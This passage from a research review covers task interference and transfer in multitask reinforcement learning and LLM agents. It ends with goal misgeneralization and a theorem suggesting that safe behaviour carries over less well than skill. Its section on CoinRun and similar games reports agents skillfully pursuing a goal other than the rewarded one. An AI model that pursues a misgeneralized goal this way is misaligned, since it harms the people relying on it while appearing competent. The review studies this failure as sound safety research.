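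Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, measured conflict between tasks and found that it became less frequent as networks grew. When each task had its own output layer, joint training hurt small networks but helped large ones, compared with agents trained on single tasks. Size alone was not enough, because enlarging a standard critic made it worse. The researchers also added normalization layers, a loss that is less sensitive to reward scale, and learned codes that identify each task. They attribute about 60% of the total improvement to the larger, normalized critic.

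A small experiment outside reinforcement learning shows the effect of network size more plainly. In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained tiny networks on pairs of tasks that shared one hidden layer. With two hidden units, the networks learned one pair perfectly but averaged 76% accuracy on each task of another pair. With seven or more units, they learned every pair perfectly.

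These explanations overlap. Unequal rewards make one task's gradient larger than another's, and a small network has fewer ways to improve one task without changing another, so gradient conflict often results from reward scale and limited network size. The evidence that these two are the deeper causes is fairly strong for methods like SAC, which rely heavily on the critic. In the PPO studies, however, gradient projection still helped.

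### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

In language models, which are far larger than these robot controllers, the training method seems to affect how much tasks interfere. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded correct answers. They trained two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on math, science, code and logic puzzles. The table shows the average gain over the original model on six benchmarks, in percentage points.

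| Training | Separate model per task | Tasks mixed | Tasks in stages | Trained separately, changes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1.5B, LoRA | +3.3 | +1.8 | −7.5 | −11.2 |
| RL, 1.5B, LoRA | +5.8 | +4.1 | +7.0 | +4.8 |
| SFT, 1.5B, all weights | +5.5 | +5.2 | −8.3 | −9.2 |
| RL, 1.5B, all weights | +9.3 | +8.9 | +10.2 | +6.6 |
| SFT, 7B, all weights | +3.8 | +4.7 | −11.7 | −16.4 |
| RL, 7B, all weights | +6.5 | +5.6 | +7.5 | +3.3 |

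For the last column, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each task and added all the resulting weight changes to the original model.

The paper's title fits the last two columns but not joint training in the strict sense. When the tasks were mixed, neither method lost much compared with separate models. On the 7B model, mixed SFT did 0.9 points better than separate training, while mixed RL did 0.9 points worse. SFT caused serious damage only when the model learned the tasks in stages or when the researchers merged separately trained models.

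Forgetting explains only part of the damage from staged training. Logic suffered most, even though it came last, after math, science and code, so no later stage could have made the model forget it. In the LoRA runs, the original model solved 31% of the logic puzzles. It solved 35% after SFT on logic alone, but only 9% after all four stages. This looks like negative transfer from the earlier stages, as with Ahn and colleagues' robot arm, which could not learn push-wall after sweep-into.

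#### Why reinforcement learning might interfere less

Zhu and colleagues explain the contrast through gradients. For a prompt x and an answer y, the score S = ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more likely. SFT follows the scores of the example answers. The main RL algorithm in the study, GRPO, has the model write a group of G answers to each prompt, here 16, and gives each answer an advantage:

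Aₖ = (rₖ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

It then averages the scores, weighted by these advantages. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so whatever the scores have in common cancels out:

g = (1/G) Σ AₖSₖ = (1/G) Σ Aₖ(Sₖ − S̄)

where S̄ is the group's average score. Suppose a group contains one correct answer with score (10, 1) and one wrong answer with score (10, −1). Their advantages are +1 and −1, so g = (0, 1), and the large shared component disappears. SFT on the correct answer would follow (10, 1), which keeps it.

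The researchers define interference I between tasks i and j as the expected inner product of their gradients, and they derive a limit on its size for each method:

SFT: |I(i, j)| ≤ Mᵢ × Mⱼ

GRPO: |I(i, j)| ≤ Vᵢ × Vⱼ

M is an upper limit on the typical length of the scores, and V is an upper limit on how much they vary within a group. V should be much smaller because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. The researchers measured a score length of about 7.1 under SFT and a within-group variation of about 0.01 under RL. The total change to the weights was also much larger under SFT, with a length of 7.4 compared with 0.03 under RL. The cosines between the weight changes for different tasks were 0.1 or more under SFT and about 0.00001 under RL, so the RL changes were almost at right angles to one another.

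This theory better explains why RL tasks might have little effect on one another than why SFT tasks harm one another. The bounds limit the size of an inner product but not its sign, and a positive inner product means that a small step for one task helps the other. Zhu and colleagues also derive that SFT gradients for different tasks should point in nearly the same direction if their scores share a large component. By Yu and colleagues' definition, such gradients don't conflict. Some of the measured SFT changes, such as those for math and code, did point in opposite directions, but the bound does not predict which ones will.

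#### Limits of the comparison

Some tasks interfere under RL too. Zhu and colleagues trained a model by RL on puzzle games such as Sudoku and mazes, then merged it with the math model. Performance fell by 4% on math and 6% on the games, and merging the games model with the code model had a similar effect. More exploration also increased interference. Sampling answers more randomly improved the math model itself but made the answers in each group more varied, which raised V. The merged model did best at a moderate level of randomness. PPO, which normalizes advantages over a whole batch instead of within each group, kept 92.9% of the separate models' performance after merging, slightly less than the 94.2% GRPO kept.

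SFT and RL also used different training data and learning rates, so the algorithm may not explain all of the difference in their results. The staged runs trained on the tasks in only one order. RL does not always preserve other skills when it can change every weight. Hu and colleagues' robot model forgot a great deal when trained this way, while both of these language models improved.

All four domains reward correct answers, and the study did not measure refusals. Weight changes from training in one domain could barely affect reasoning tasks in the others and still affect the model's tendency to behave safely.

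### Two ways of learning to adapt

Joint training prepares an agent for tasks it has practiced, while meta-learning trains it to adapt to new ones. During meta-training, the agent gets a little experience of each of many tasks, and training improves how well it performs after that experience. Researchers then test it on new tasks, again after a little experience.

The best-known gradient-based method is MAML, from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). It looks for starting weights from which one or a few gradient steps produce a good policy:

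1. Choose a task and let the policy with starting weights θ act in it for a few episodes.
2. Take a gradient step on that experience to get adapted weights, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the loss on this task and α is the step size.
3. Let the adapted policy act in the same task, and measure its loss L(θ′).
4. After doing this for several tasks, change θ so that the average of L(θ′) falls.

The fourth step updates the starting weights based on how well the adapted weights perform. Good starting weights therefore need not perform well before adaptation.

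RL² is a memory-based alternative whose policy takes in the whole history of states, actions and rewards, as McLean and colleagues describe in *Meta-World+*. Meta-training teaches the network how to use this history. For example, an agent that has moved left without reward can then try moving right, with no change to its weights. Clearing the history undoes the adaptation, as emptying an experience memory does.

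### Negative adaptation

Adapting can make a policy worse at the task it is adapting to, an effect that Deleu and Bengio (2018) named negative adaptation. In *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, they used MAML to train policies for two simulated bodies, Half-Cheetah and Ant. Each task rewarded the agent for moving at a particular speed. After meta-training, they compared the policy's total reward before and after a single gradient step, which used about 20 episodes of experience.

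The step usually helped, but total reward fell markedly for target speeds between 0.6 and 1.1 with Half-Cheetah and between 0.6 and 1.6 with Ant, even though meta-training had covered such speeds. The starting policy already did best at these speeds. Deleu and Bengio believe it had become too specialized in them, so the step had little to improve and could easily do damage.

They saw a milder version when the task was to run forward or backward. Half-Cheetah's starting policy was much better at running backward, and adaptation improved its backward running much less than its forward running. Ant started out equally good at both and improved equally on both.

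Negative adaptation differs from the negative transfer in earlier experiments because the harmful experience comes from the target task itself. Meta-training had made the policy good at moderate speeds, but 20 episodes at one of those speeds made it worse at that speed.

*Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found a different pattern with a simulated humanoid that had to run in various directions. MAML became too specialized in certain directions, and its performance in many of the directions it had neglected during training got worse after adaptation. Harm can therefore occur where the starting policy is weak as well as where it is strong, so a user could not avoid it by adapting the agent only to tasks it does badly.

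### Tasks outside the training range

Deleu and Bengio also tested speeds outside the range used in meta-training. Total reward declined as the speeds moved further from that range, but the adapted policy kept roughly the same advantage over the starting policy. In this experiment, negative adaptation happened only on familiar tasks. However, the unfamiliar tasks differed only in target speed, with the same body and physics.

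Meta-World provides a harder test because its held-out tasks require different movements. In *Meta-World+*, McLean and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on five others, after ten episodes of adaptation to each. MAML and RL² both had only modest success, and with the new rewards their results did not differ statistically significantly. MAML did about as well on held-out tasks after training on 10 tasks as on 45. RL² did much worse with the old rewards, probably because its input includes raw rewards, whose scale varied so much. The researchers scored the agents only after adaptation, so these results cannot show whether adapting made performance worse on any task.

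Ordinary multitask training can also prepare an agent for new tasks. Nauman and colleagues trained networks on many tasks, then on new ones. On average, these networks learned the new tasks faster than networks starting from random weights, and the advantage grew with network size and the number of earlier tasks. The researchers also tried freezing all the weights and learning only a short code for the new task from fewer than a thousand steps of experience. This keeps the network's behavior on the old tasks the same but does not guarantee good results on the new one.

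### Why optimizing an average permits harm

Suppose a policy scores 90, 40 and 20 on three tasks before adaptation and 75, 70 and 65 afterwards. Its average rises from 50 to 70, although it loses 15 points on the first task. MAML's objective includes only the scores after adaptation, so it adds no extra penalty for this loss. A one-point gain on the first task counts exactly as much as a one-point gain on the third.

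Joint training has the same weakness. In the two-weight example, training on the plain average made task 2 worse because task 1 gained more. With many tasks, the average can rise even when one task loses a lot. If 99 tasks each gain one point and a test of whether a robot stops for a person loses 50, the average still rises by 0.49 points.

Changing the weights of the tasks helps only if someone knows in advance which ones need protection. Deleu and Bengio proposed a more general remedy. Let Γ be a policy's total reward on a task before adaptation minus its total reward afterwards, so that a positive Γ means harm. They kept MAML's average objective but added a constraint:

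Pr( Pr(Γ ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability covers chance variation within one task, and the outer one covers the choice of task. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, adaptation would have to avoid harm at least 95% of the time on at least 90% of tasks. The remaining 10% of tasks would have no protection, and could include the most dangerous ones.

The constraint is also hard to optimize. In Deleu and Bengio's early experiments, it did not significantly reduce negative adaptation. A simpler safeguard is to test the policy before and after each update and keep the better version, but Deleu and Bengio hoped to avoid this because every comparison takes more trials. On a real robot, a trial with a worse policy can cause physical damage.

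## Language-model agents trained in one environment and tested in others

A language model can attempt tasks in environments it wasn't trained in, because pretraining has taught it to follow instructions and guess at sensible actions. Researchers can therefore measure immediate transfer by testing a model in several environments, training it in one, and testing it in all of them again. Nearly all the experiments below measure how well agents do harmless tasks, not whether they refuse harmful ones.

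### Five text environments

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses five text-based environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online store for a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items from Minecraft. In ALFWorld, it does household chores such as heating food and putting it away, and in BabyAI, it finds objects in a grid world. WebShop has only two commands, "search" and "click", while ALFWorld has thirteen.

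The researchers trained two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using the GRPO algorithm. Training in an environment raised the score there by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one, but raised scores in the other four environments by an average of only 3.3 and 3.4 points. Memorizing particular tasks does not explain this gap. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose by 60 points, but what it learned mostly did not carry over to other environments.

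Training two models separately in each of five environments and testing them in the other four gives 40 measurements of transfer. Scores rose in 28 and fell in 12. Nine of the losses were smaller than 3 points. Two of the three large losses followed training in BabyAI. The third was in the 7B model's ALFWorld score, which fell from 26.56 to 16.75 after training in SearchQA. The table shows how BabyAI training affected each model.

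| Tested in | 7B before | 7B after | Change | 3B before | 3B after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 67.00 | 88.79 | +21.79 | 61.83 | 86.55 | +24.72 |
| WebShop | 28.59 | 10.25 | −18.34 | 15.30 | 28.36 | +13.06 |
| SearchQA | 31.19 | 29.41 | −1.78 | 23.66 | 22.63 | −1.03 |
| TextCraft | 33.63 | 39.25 | +5.62 | 14.50 | 16.75 | +2.25 |
| ALFWorld | 26.56 | 28.13 | +1.57 | 13.19 | 4.50 | −8.69 |
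| Average of the last four | | | −3.23 | | | +1.40 |

For the 7B model, the average change outside BabyAI is

(−18.34 − 1.78 + 5.62 + 1.57) / 4 = −3.23

The model lost almost two thirds of its WebShop score but improved in two of the other three environments, so its small average loss does not mean slight harm everywhere. Without WebShop, the average would be +1.80. The 3B model lost about two thirds of its ALFWorld score, yet its average is positive.

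The two models also changed in opposite directions. The small model started far behind the large one on WebShop, but after the same kind of training it scored nearly three times as high. The results have no margins of error, so it is unclear how much of this contrast would recur if the researchers repeated the training.

### The list of valid actions

Of the five environments, only BabyAI shows the agent a list of valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues believe the agent came to depend on this list, got worse at planning over many steps, and then chose invalid actions where no list was available.

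This could explain the 7B model's failure in WebShop, but it doesn't fit the other results in the table well. None of the other four environments provides such a list, yet the 7B model improved in two of them, and the 3B model nearly doubled its WebShop score.

A small follow-up experiment tested the explanation directly. The experimenters trained the 3B model in two versions of BabyAI, identical except that one showed the list at every step and the other gave only some general examples of commands at the start. They then tested both trained models in BabyAI, with and without the list, and in ALFWorld.

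| Model | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.013 |
| Trained with the list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.013 |
| Trained without the list | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.013 |

Hiding the list lowered performance by 0.085 for the untrained model but only 0.048 for the model trained with the list, so training had not made the model more dependent on it. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld didn't help either model. The experimenters concluded that the list did not cause the poor transfer.

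That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. They trained each version only once. The gain in BabyAI was about 0.05, compared with 25 points on a 100-point scale for Xi and colleagues' 3B model, so the training may have been too weak to do much damage elsewhere. An ALFWorld score of 0.013, or one success in 80 games, left almost no room for a decline. Above all, the experiment included neither the 7B model nor WebShop, where the large drop occurred. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that agents come to depend on the list within BabyAI, but the cause of the WebShop drop remains unknown.

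The experimenters suggest instead that BabyAI teaches an agent to head straight for the nearest plausible object, while ALFWorld requires searching several rooms and remembering what has already happened. In one ALFWorld game, an agent trained in BabyAI looked for an apple in the fridge, found none, picked up a potato and got stuck trying to use it. But the untrained model failed just as often in ALFWorld, so training in BabyAI may not have caused this mistake.

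Other work does support the general idea. *Gym-V* (2026), which covers agents that act on images, attributes its strongest negative transfer to default strategies that work in the source environment but are wrong in the target. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows how agents can develop habits suited to their training environment. One search agent trained with a live search engine whose result summaries often contained the answer, and it went from opening about 2.5 full pages per task to 1.5. Another trained with a simulated search engine that left details out of the summaries, and it went from 2.5 pages to 4.

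### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues also took 7B models already trained in one environment and trained them in a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The next table averages their results for each environment. The first column of numbers measures forgetting, and the second measures transfer by comparing the final score with that of a model trained only in that environment.

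| Environment | As first environment: change after the second stage | As second environment: difference from training there alone |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | −0.6 | −3.7 |
| SearchQA | −0.9 | −4.1 |
| TextCraft | −5.9 | −0.1 |
| ALFWorld | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| BabyAI | +0.7 | −3.7 |
| Average | −2.0 | −2.3 |

Forgetting was low. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.88 to 71.63 after training in SearchQA. In 15 of the 20 runs, a model trained in two environments in sequence scored lower in the second than a model trained only there. These results don't support Xi and colleagues' conclusion that sequential training generally matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone. Most of the differences were small, but a model trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.59 in BabyAI, compared with 88.79 for a model trained only in BabyAI.

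In that run, training in ALFWorld at first raised the model's BabyAI score from 67.00 to 72.91, but the model then learned BabyAI less well. When BabyAI was followed by WebShop, the WebShop score at first dropped to 10.25, but further training brought it to 83.60, not far below the 86.50 of a model trained only in WebShop.

Models retained skills they had practiced directly better than skills they had picked up in other environments. BabyAI training lowered a WebShop-trained model's WebShop score by only 0.12 points. A TextCraft-trained model had scored 38.30 in WebShop without training there, and BabyAI training cut this to 23.00. A SearchQA-trained model, which had also never trained in WebShop, lost much less, falling from 47.07 to 44.36. SearchQA may have taught it a more durable skill, because both environments reward good search queries. Xi and colleagues observed that the untrained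 model tended to paste the whole WebShop instruction into the search bar, while the SearchQA-trained model searched for the key details.

The order of training also affected scores in environments the models had not trained in. Models trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.63 in TextCraft and 24.06 in ALFWorld. Models trained in the reverse order scored 25.00 and 14.06. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI works better as the first step because it gives more detailed feedback and is easier. But in WebShop the reverse order scored higher, at 44.36 compared with 33.71.

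The researchers also trained models in all five environments one after another, in a few different orders. The final scores were close to those of a model trained on a mixture of all five, and the order made little difference. Forgetting was more noticeable in ALFWorld and SearchQA, the two environments where training elsewhere had also helped least.

#### A second test with the same model

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, trained the same 7B model in ALFWorld and WebShop, in both orders, and found positive transfer. With GRPO in both stages, training first in ALFWorld raised WebShop success from 64.3% to 70.0%, and training first in WebShop raised ALFWorld success from 74.4% to 78.0%. The models also forgot almost nothing from the first stage. ALFWorld success went from 74.4% to 74.2% after training in WebShop, and WebShop success went from 64.3% to 65.0% after training in ALFWorld.

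Supervised training on expert demonstrations was much more harmful. When Fu and colleagues used it for the second stage, ALFWorld success fell from 74.4% to 69.3%, and WebShop success fell from 64.3% to 29.4%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' theory that tasks interfere less under reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues' own method relies on reinforcement learning and adds a demonstration only when all eight of the model's attempts at a task fail. The method with GRPO kept success on the earlier task at 75.5% in ALFWorld and 68.3% in WebShop.

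The two studies found opposite patterns of immediate transfer, even though they used the same model. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, ALFWorld training raised the WebShop score from 28.59 to 34.31, and WebShop training lowered the ALFWorld score from 26.56 to 24.13. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, ALFWorld training lowered the WebShop score from 26.4 to 22.0, and WebShop training raised ALFWorld success from 14.8% to 24.2%.

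These comparisons depend on how the untrained model was prompted. When Fu and colleagues prompted it to reason before each action, it scored 46.2 in WebShop and 31.2% in ALFWorld. Against those scores, both of their changes would be losses. A difference of a few points between environments is therefore weak evidence of benefit or harm unless the prompt and other settings are the same before and after training.

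### Which training environments do the most damage

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found harm more consistently than Xi and colleagues did. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (a text simulation of laboratory experiments).

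The original model almost always failed in WebShop and SciWorld, so any further loss would have been invisible. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other had supervised training on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then ran 150 steps of GRPO in a single environment, repeated each experiment with three random seeds, and averaged the last four saved versions of the model.

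When training started from the supervised model, all 12 scores outside the training environment fell. The table gives success rates in percent and two properties of each training environment.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere (points) | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | | | |
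| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |

Some of the loss is forgetting, since the starting model had already seen examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. Sokoban was new to the model, so the loss there is negative transfer in the strict sense.

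The other starting model had larger losses but also two small gains. Its success rate in ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after training in WebShop. Its success rate in Sokoban rose from 12.5% to 14.0% after training in ALFWorld and to 12.8% after training in WebShop.

#### State richness and planning complexity

Liu and colleagues connect the size of the damage to two properties of the training environment. *State information richness* is how much information the agent must process at each step, which they measure by the number of characters in an observation. *Planning complexity* is how hard it is to make a long plan, which they measure by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. Training on Sokoban and SciWorld, which score fairly high on both measures, did the least damage. WebShop has long observations but needs less planning. ALFWorld has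 short observations, and training on it did the most damage.

The realism of the training environment mattered less for transfer. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling everyday objects, but training in ALFWorld hurt performance in SciWorld more than training in the abstract puzzle Sokoban did.

Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative, not conclusive. The differences in planning complexity are also small, since ALFWorld averages 42.0 steps and SciWorld 43.5. The pattern also doesn't match Xi and colleagues' results, where training on ALFWorld raised both models' average scores in other environments.

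Training in SciWorld might also have done less damage because the model learned less there. Its success rate rose by only 20 points, compared with 61 in ALFWorld. To check this, the researchers trained for longer in SciWorld and Sokoban. The gain in SciWorld roughly doubled, and the average loss in other environments grew from 2.2 to 4.0 points. In Sokoban, the gain rose from 36 to more than 60 points, and the loss grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points. The amount of learning therefore explains part of the difference. But ALFWorld training caused a larger loss, 6.7 points, even though its gain was about the same as in the longer Sokoban run.

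### Three changes to training

Liu and colleagues then tested whether richer observations would reduce the damage. They added irrelevant text, such as a remark that a wall is blue, to the observations in half of the training attempts and left the tasks, actions and rewards unchanged.

Of the 15 scores compared in other environments, 11 were higher with the added text, three were lower and one was the same. The average improvement was 2.8 points. The largest improvements were in WebShop success, which was 9 or 10 points higher with the added text after training in ALFWorld or Sokoban. After Sokoban training, for example, the rate was 24.8% with the added text and 15.0% without it, both below the starting rate of 34.4%. Only one of the 15 scores ended above its starting level. That was success in ALFWorld after WebShop training, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8%.

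This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of four environments because the researchers changed the observations and kept the task the same. It shows that irrelevant text can limit the damage, but the reason may be that the model practiced ignoring distractions, not the amount of information.

Supervised training before reinforcement learning protected performance in the environments it covered. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without supervised training, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model with it. Performance in Sokoban, which the supervised training did not cover, became more vulnerable to decline. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, Sokoban success stayed at about 12.5% in the model without supervised training but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with it. The supervised examples from ALFWorld and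 WebShop were the model's own attempts, including failed ones, so even imperfect examples seem to have helped preserve a skill.

The third change was to turn off step-by-step reasoning, so that the model gave its next action without writing out its thoughts first. This sometimes improved performance in the training environment but often hurt it elsewhere. When ALFWorld training started from the model that had already had supervised training, success in WebShop was 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without it. There were exceptions, such as Sokoban after WebShop training, where success was 9.0% with reasoning and 12.5% without it. Liu and colleagues turned reasoning off during testing as well as training, and compared the results with a starting model that could reason. Some of the loss may therefore come from having to act without reasoning during the test, not from what the model learned.

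### When training helps elsewhere

Training in one environment can also bring large benefits in another, especially when the two share the same underlying task. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model in six environments where an agent negotiates for a user. Two of these, Craigslist and Marketplace, involve haggling over a price. On a scale from 0 to 1, training in Craigslist raised the score in Marketplace from 0.174 to 0.491, and training in Marketplace raised the score in Craigslist from 0.318 to 0.502.

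Training in Calendar, where the agent arranges a meeting at a time its user prefers, slightly improved performance in a game about dividing items, but lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167 and the job negotiation score from 0.479 to 0.311. These scores fell even though all six environments have the same general purpose, to get a good deal for the user.

Hua and colleagues used these measurements to choose an order for training one model in all six environments. They put Calendar first, so that it could not damage bargaining skills learned later, and placed the two price environments next to each other. The final model averaged 0.627, slightly above the 0.619 that six separate specialists averaged in their own environments. The average was 0.562 with an order that reversed these principles and 0.578 with a random order. With the best order, the model scored 0.742 on Calendar, compared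 with 0.540 for the Calendar specialist. They tried only one order of each kind, so chance may account for part of the difference.

Training across many environments can help with unfamiliar ones too. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, includes reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks from a collection of artificial tool environments. This stage raised the score on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, from 34.95% to 42.75%, and the score on Tau2-Retail, a test of retail customer service, from 74.0% to 83.8%.

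*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training a model to predict how an environment will respond to an action, instead of choosing the action, brings gains in other environments too. Reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone raised the model's prediction score by 14.2 points for terminals, 11.8 for web search, 11.5 for software engineering and 5.0 for other tools. Prediction training in several environments, with no tool use, also made a model better at acting, raising its scores by 9.0 to 11.3 points on three agent benchmarks from outside those environments. Knowing how environments respond to actions may transfer more widely than a strategy that earns reward in one of them.

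Developers of large models also mix environments to avoid harm. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes reinforcement learning in 21 environments at once, including math, code, chat, safety and various agent tasks. Training in all of them together gave stable gains, while training in a single environment caused severe losses on other benchmarks. Since the mixture included safety, this result does not show whether safe behavior would survive training on only the other tasks.

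## Theory and simulation on whether safety carries over less well than skill

An agent can keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Most earlier work on generalization studied agents that lose their skills in a new setting and do nothing sensible. More recent theory suggests that safe behavior may be harder to carry over than skill, even for an agent that is perfectly safe on every training task.

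### Goal misgeneralization

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still went to the end of the level but usually ignored the coin. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

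To distinguish this failure from incompetence, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's behavior. Let τ be the record of what the agent did in the new environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward there and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of that record averaged over agents that pursue various rewards, and p_dev(τ) is the same probability averaged over policies that pursue no particular reward. The behavior then looks purposeful, but its purpose differs from the one rewarded in training.

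Similar failures occurred in other games. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys earned nothing.

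More varied training helped. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the training levels was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. Both methods require someone to know which feature of the levels to vary. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that acquired the right goal by continuing to learn in the new levels without information about their rewards.

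Safe behavior could fail to carry over in the same way. An agent that has practiced only where the quickest route was also harmless might learn to take the quickest route rather than to avoid harm. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, which can only cause accidents.

### The mapping from task to controller

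In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) looked for a reason, other than flaws in training methods, why safety might carry over less well than skill. They study imitation learning, in which a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher" policy on some tasks and then must act as the teacher would on others. A safe teacher guards against risks while doing each task, and an unsafe teacher does the same tasks but ignores the risks. They argue that the right action depends on the task in a more complicated way when the agent also has to be safe.

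They prove a version of this for a standard problem in control theory. The state of a system, x, changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ

where u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Matrix A describes how much of the current state persists, and B describes how strongly actions affect it. At each step the agent pays a cost of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The matrix Q sets the penalty for each kind of deviation from zero, and R sets the penalty for acting. In this theory, tasks differ only in Q. The best policy takes the action u = Kx, where x is the state and K is a matrix called the controller. The best controller changes with the task, so each teacher has its own mapping from Q to K.

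The unsafe teacher uses the linear-quadratic regulator, which minimizes expected cost when disturbances are random and average out to zero. The safe teacher uses an "H∞-robust" controller, which minimizes cost under the worst disturbances of a given total size. Safety here means coping with disturbances, not avoiding forbidden places or refusing requests.

To compare the two mappings, the researchers use the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input:

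Lip(K) = largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

This quantity is the maximum steepness of the mapping from tasks to controllers. A student sees the teacher's controller only for the training tasks and has to guess the controllers for tasks between them. Where the mapping is steep, a guess can be far off even if a training task is close by.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The main result, Theorem 1, is

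Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / ( ‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ) × Lip(K_unsafe)

For the matrices on the right, ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The alignment factor α lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if the system has a single direction in which deviations persist longest, actions have the strongest effect and acting is penalized least. When ‖A‖ is very small, the fraction can be very large, so the safe mapping can be many times steeper than the unsafe one.

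The theorem needs three assumptions:

1. The system settles quickly without any control: ‖A‖ < 1 / (1 + √2 + √2‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖).
2. A, B and D are symmetric, and A, B, D and R all commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. This lets the researchers split the problem into separate one-dimensional problems.
3. In at least one of the directions that determine α, A and D are not zero.

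Slutzky and colleagues first prove an upper limit on the steepness of the unsafe mapping. They then find a group of tasks for which the safe controller has a simple formula and calculate how steeply it changes there. The theorem combines the two results.

### A one-dimensional example

In one dimension, the matrices are ordinary numbers and α is 1. Let B = 0.5 and R = 1. The first assumption then requires A to be below about 0.36, and the guaranteed ratio between the two Lipschitz constants is

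1 / ( A × (2 + 4 × 0.25) ) = 1 / (3A)

If A is 0.05, the safe mapping is at least 6.7 times as steep as the unsafe one. If A is 0.35, it is at least 0.95 times as steep, so it could be less steep than the unsafe one.

The guarantee is weaker than it could be. In this example, the steepness of the unsafe mapping is at most 1.5A, and that of the safe one is at least 0.5 / (1 − A). The ratio of safe to unsafe steepness is therefore at least 1 / (3A(1 − A)), but the last step of the published proof drops the factor 1 / (1 − A). The upper limit is also loose. In one dimension, the exact steepness is 0.5A / (1 − A²) for the unsafe mapping and 0.5 / (1 − A) for the safe one, so the true ratio is 1 + 1/A.

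| | A = 0.05 | A = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio guaranteed by Theorem 1 | 6.7 | 0.95 |
| Ratio guaranteed if the proof keeps the dropped factor | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Exact steepness of the unsafe mapping | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| Exact steepness of the safe mapping | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Exact ratio | 21 | 3.9 |

Even where the theorem guarantees nothing, the safe mapping is almost four times as steep as the unsafe one. With A = 0.35, raising Q from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the unsafe controller's strength from 0.019 to 0.037 and the safe controller's from 0.077 to 0.154.

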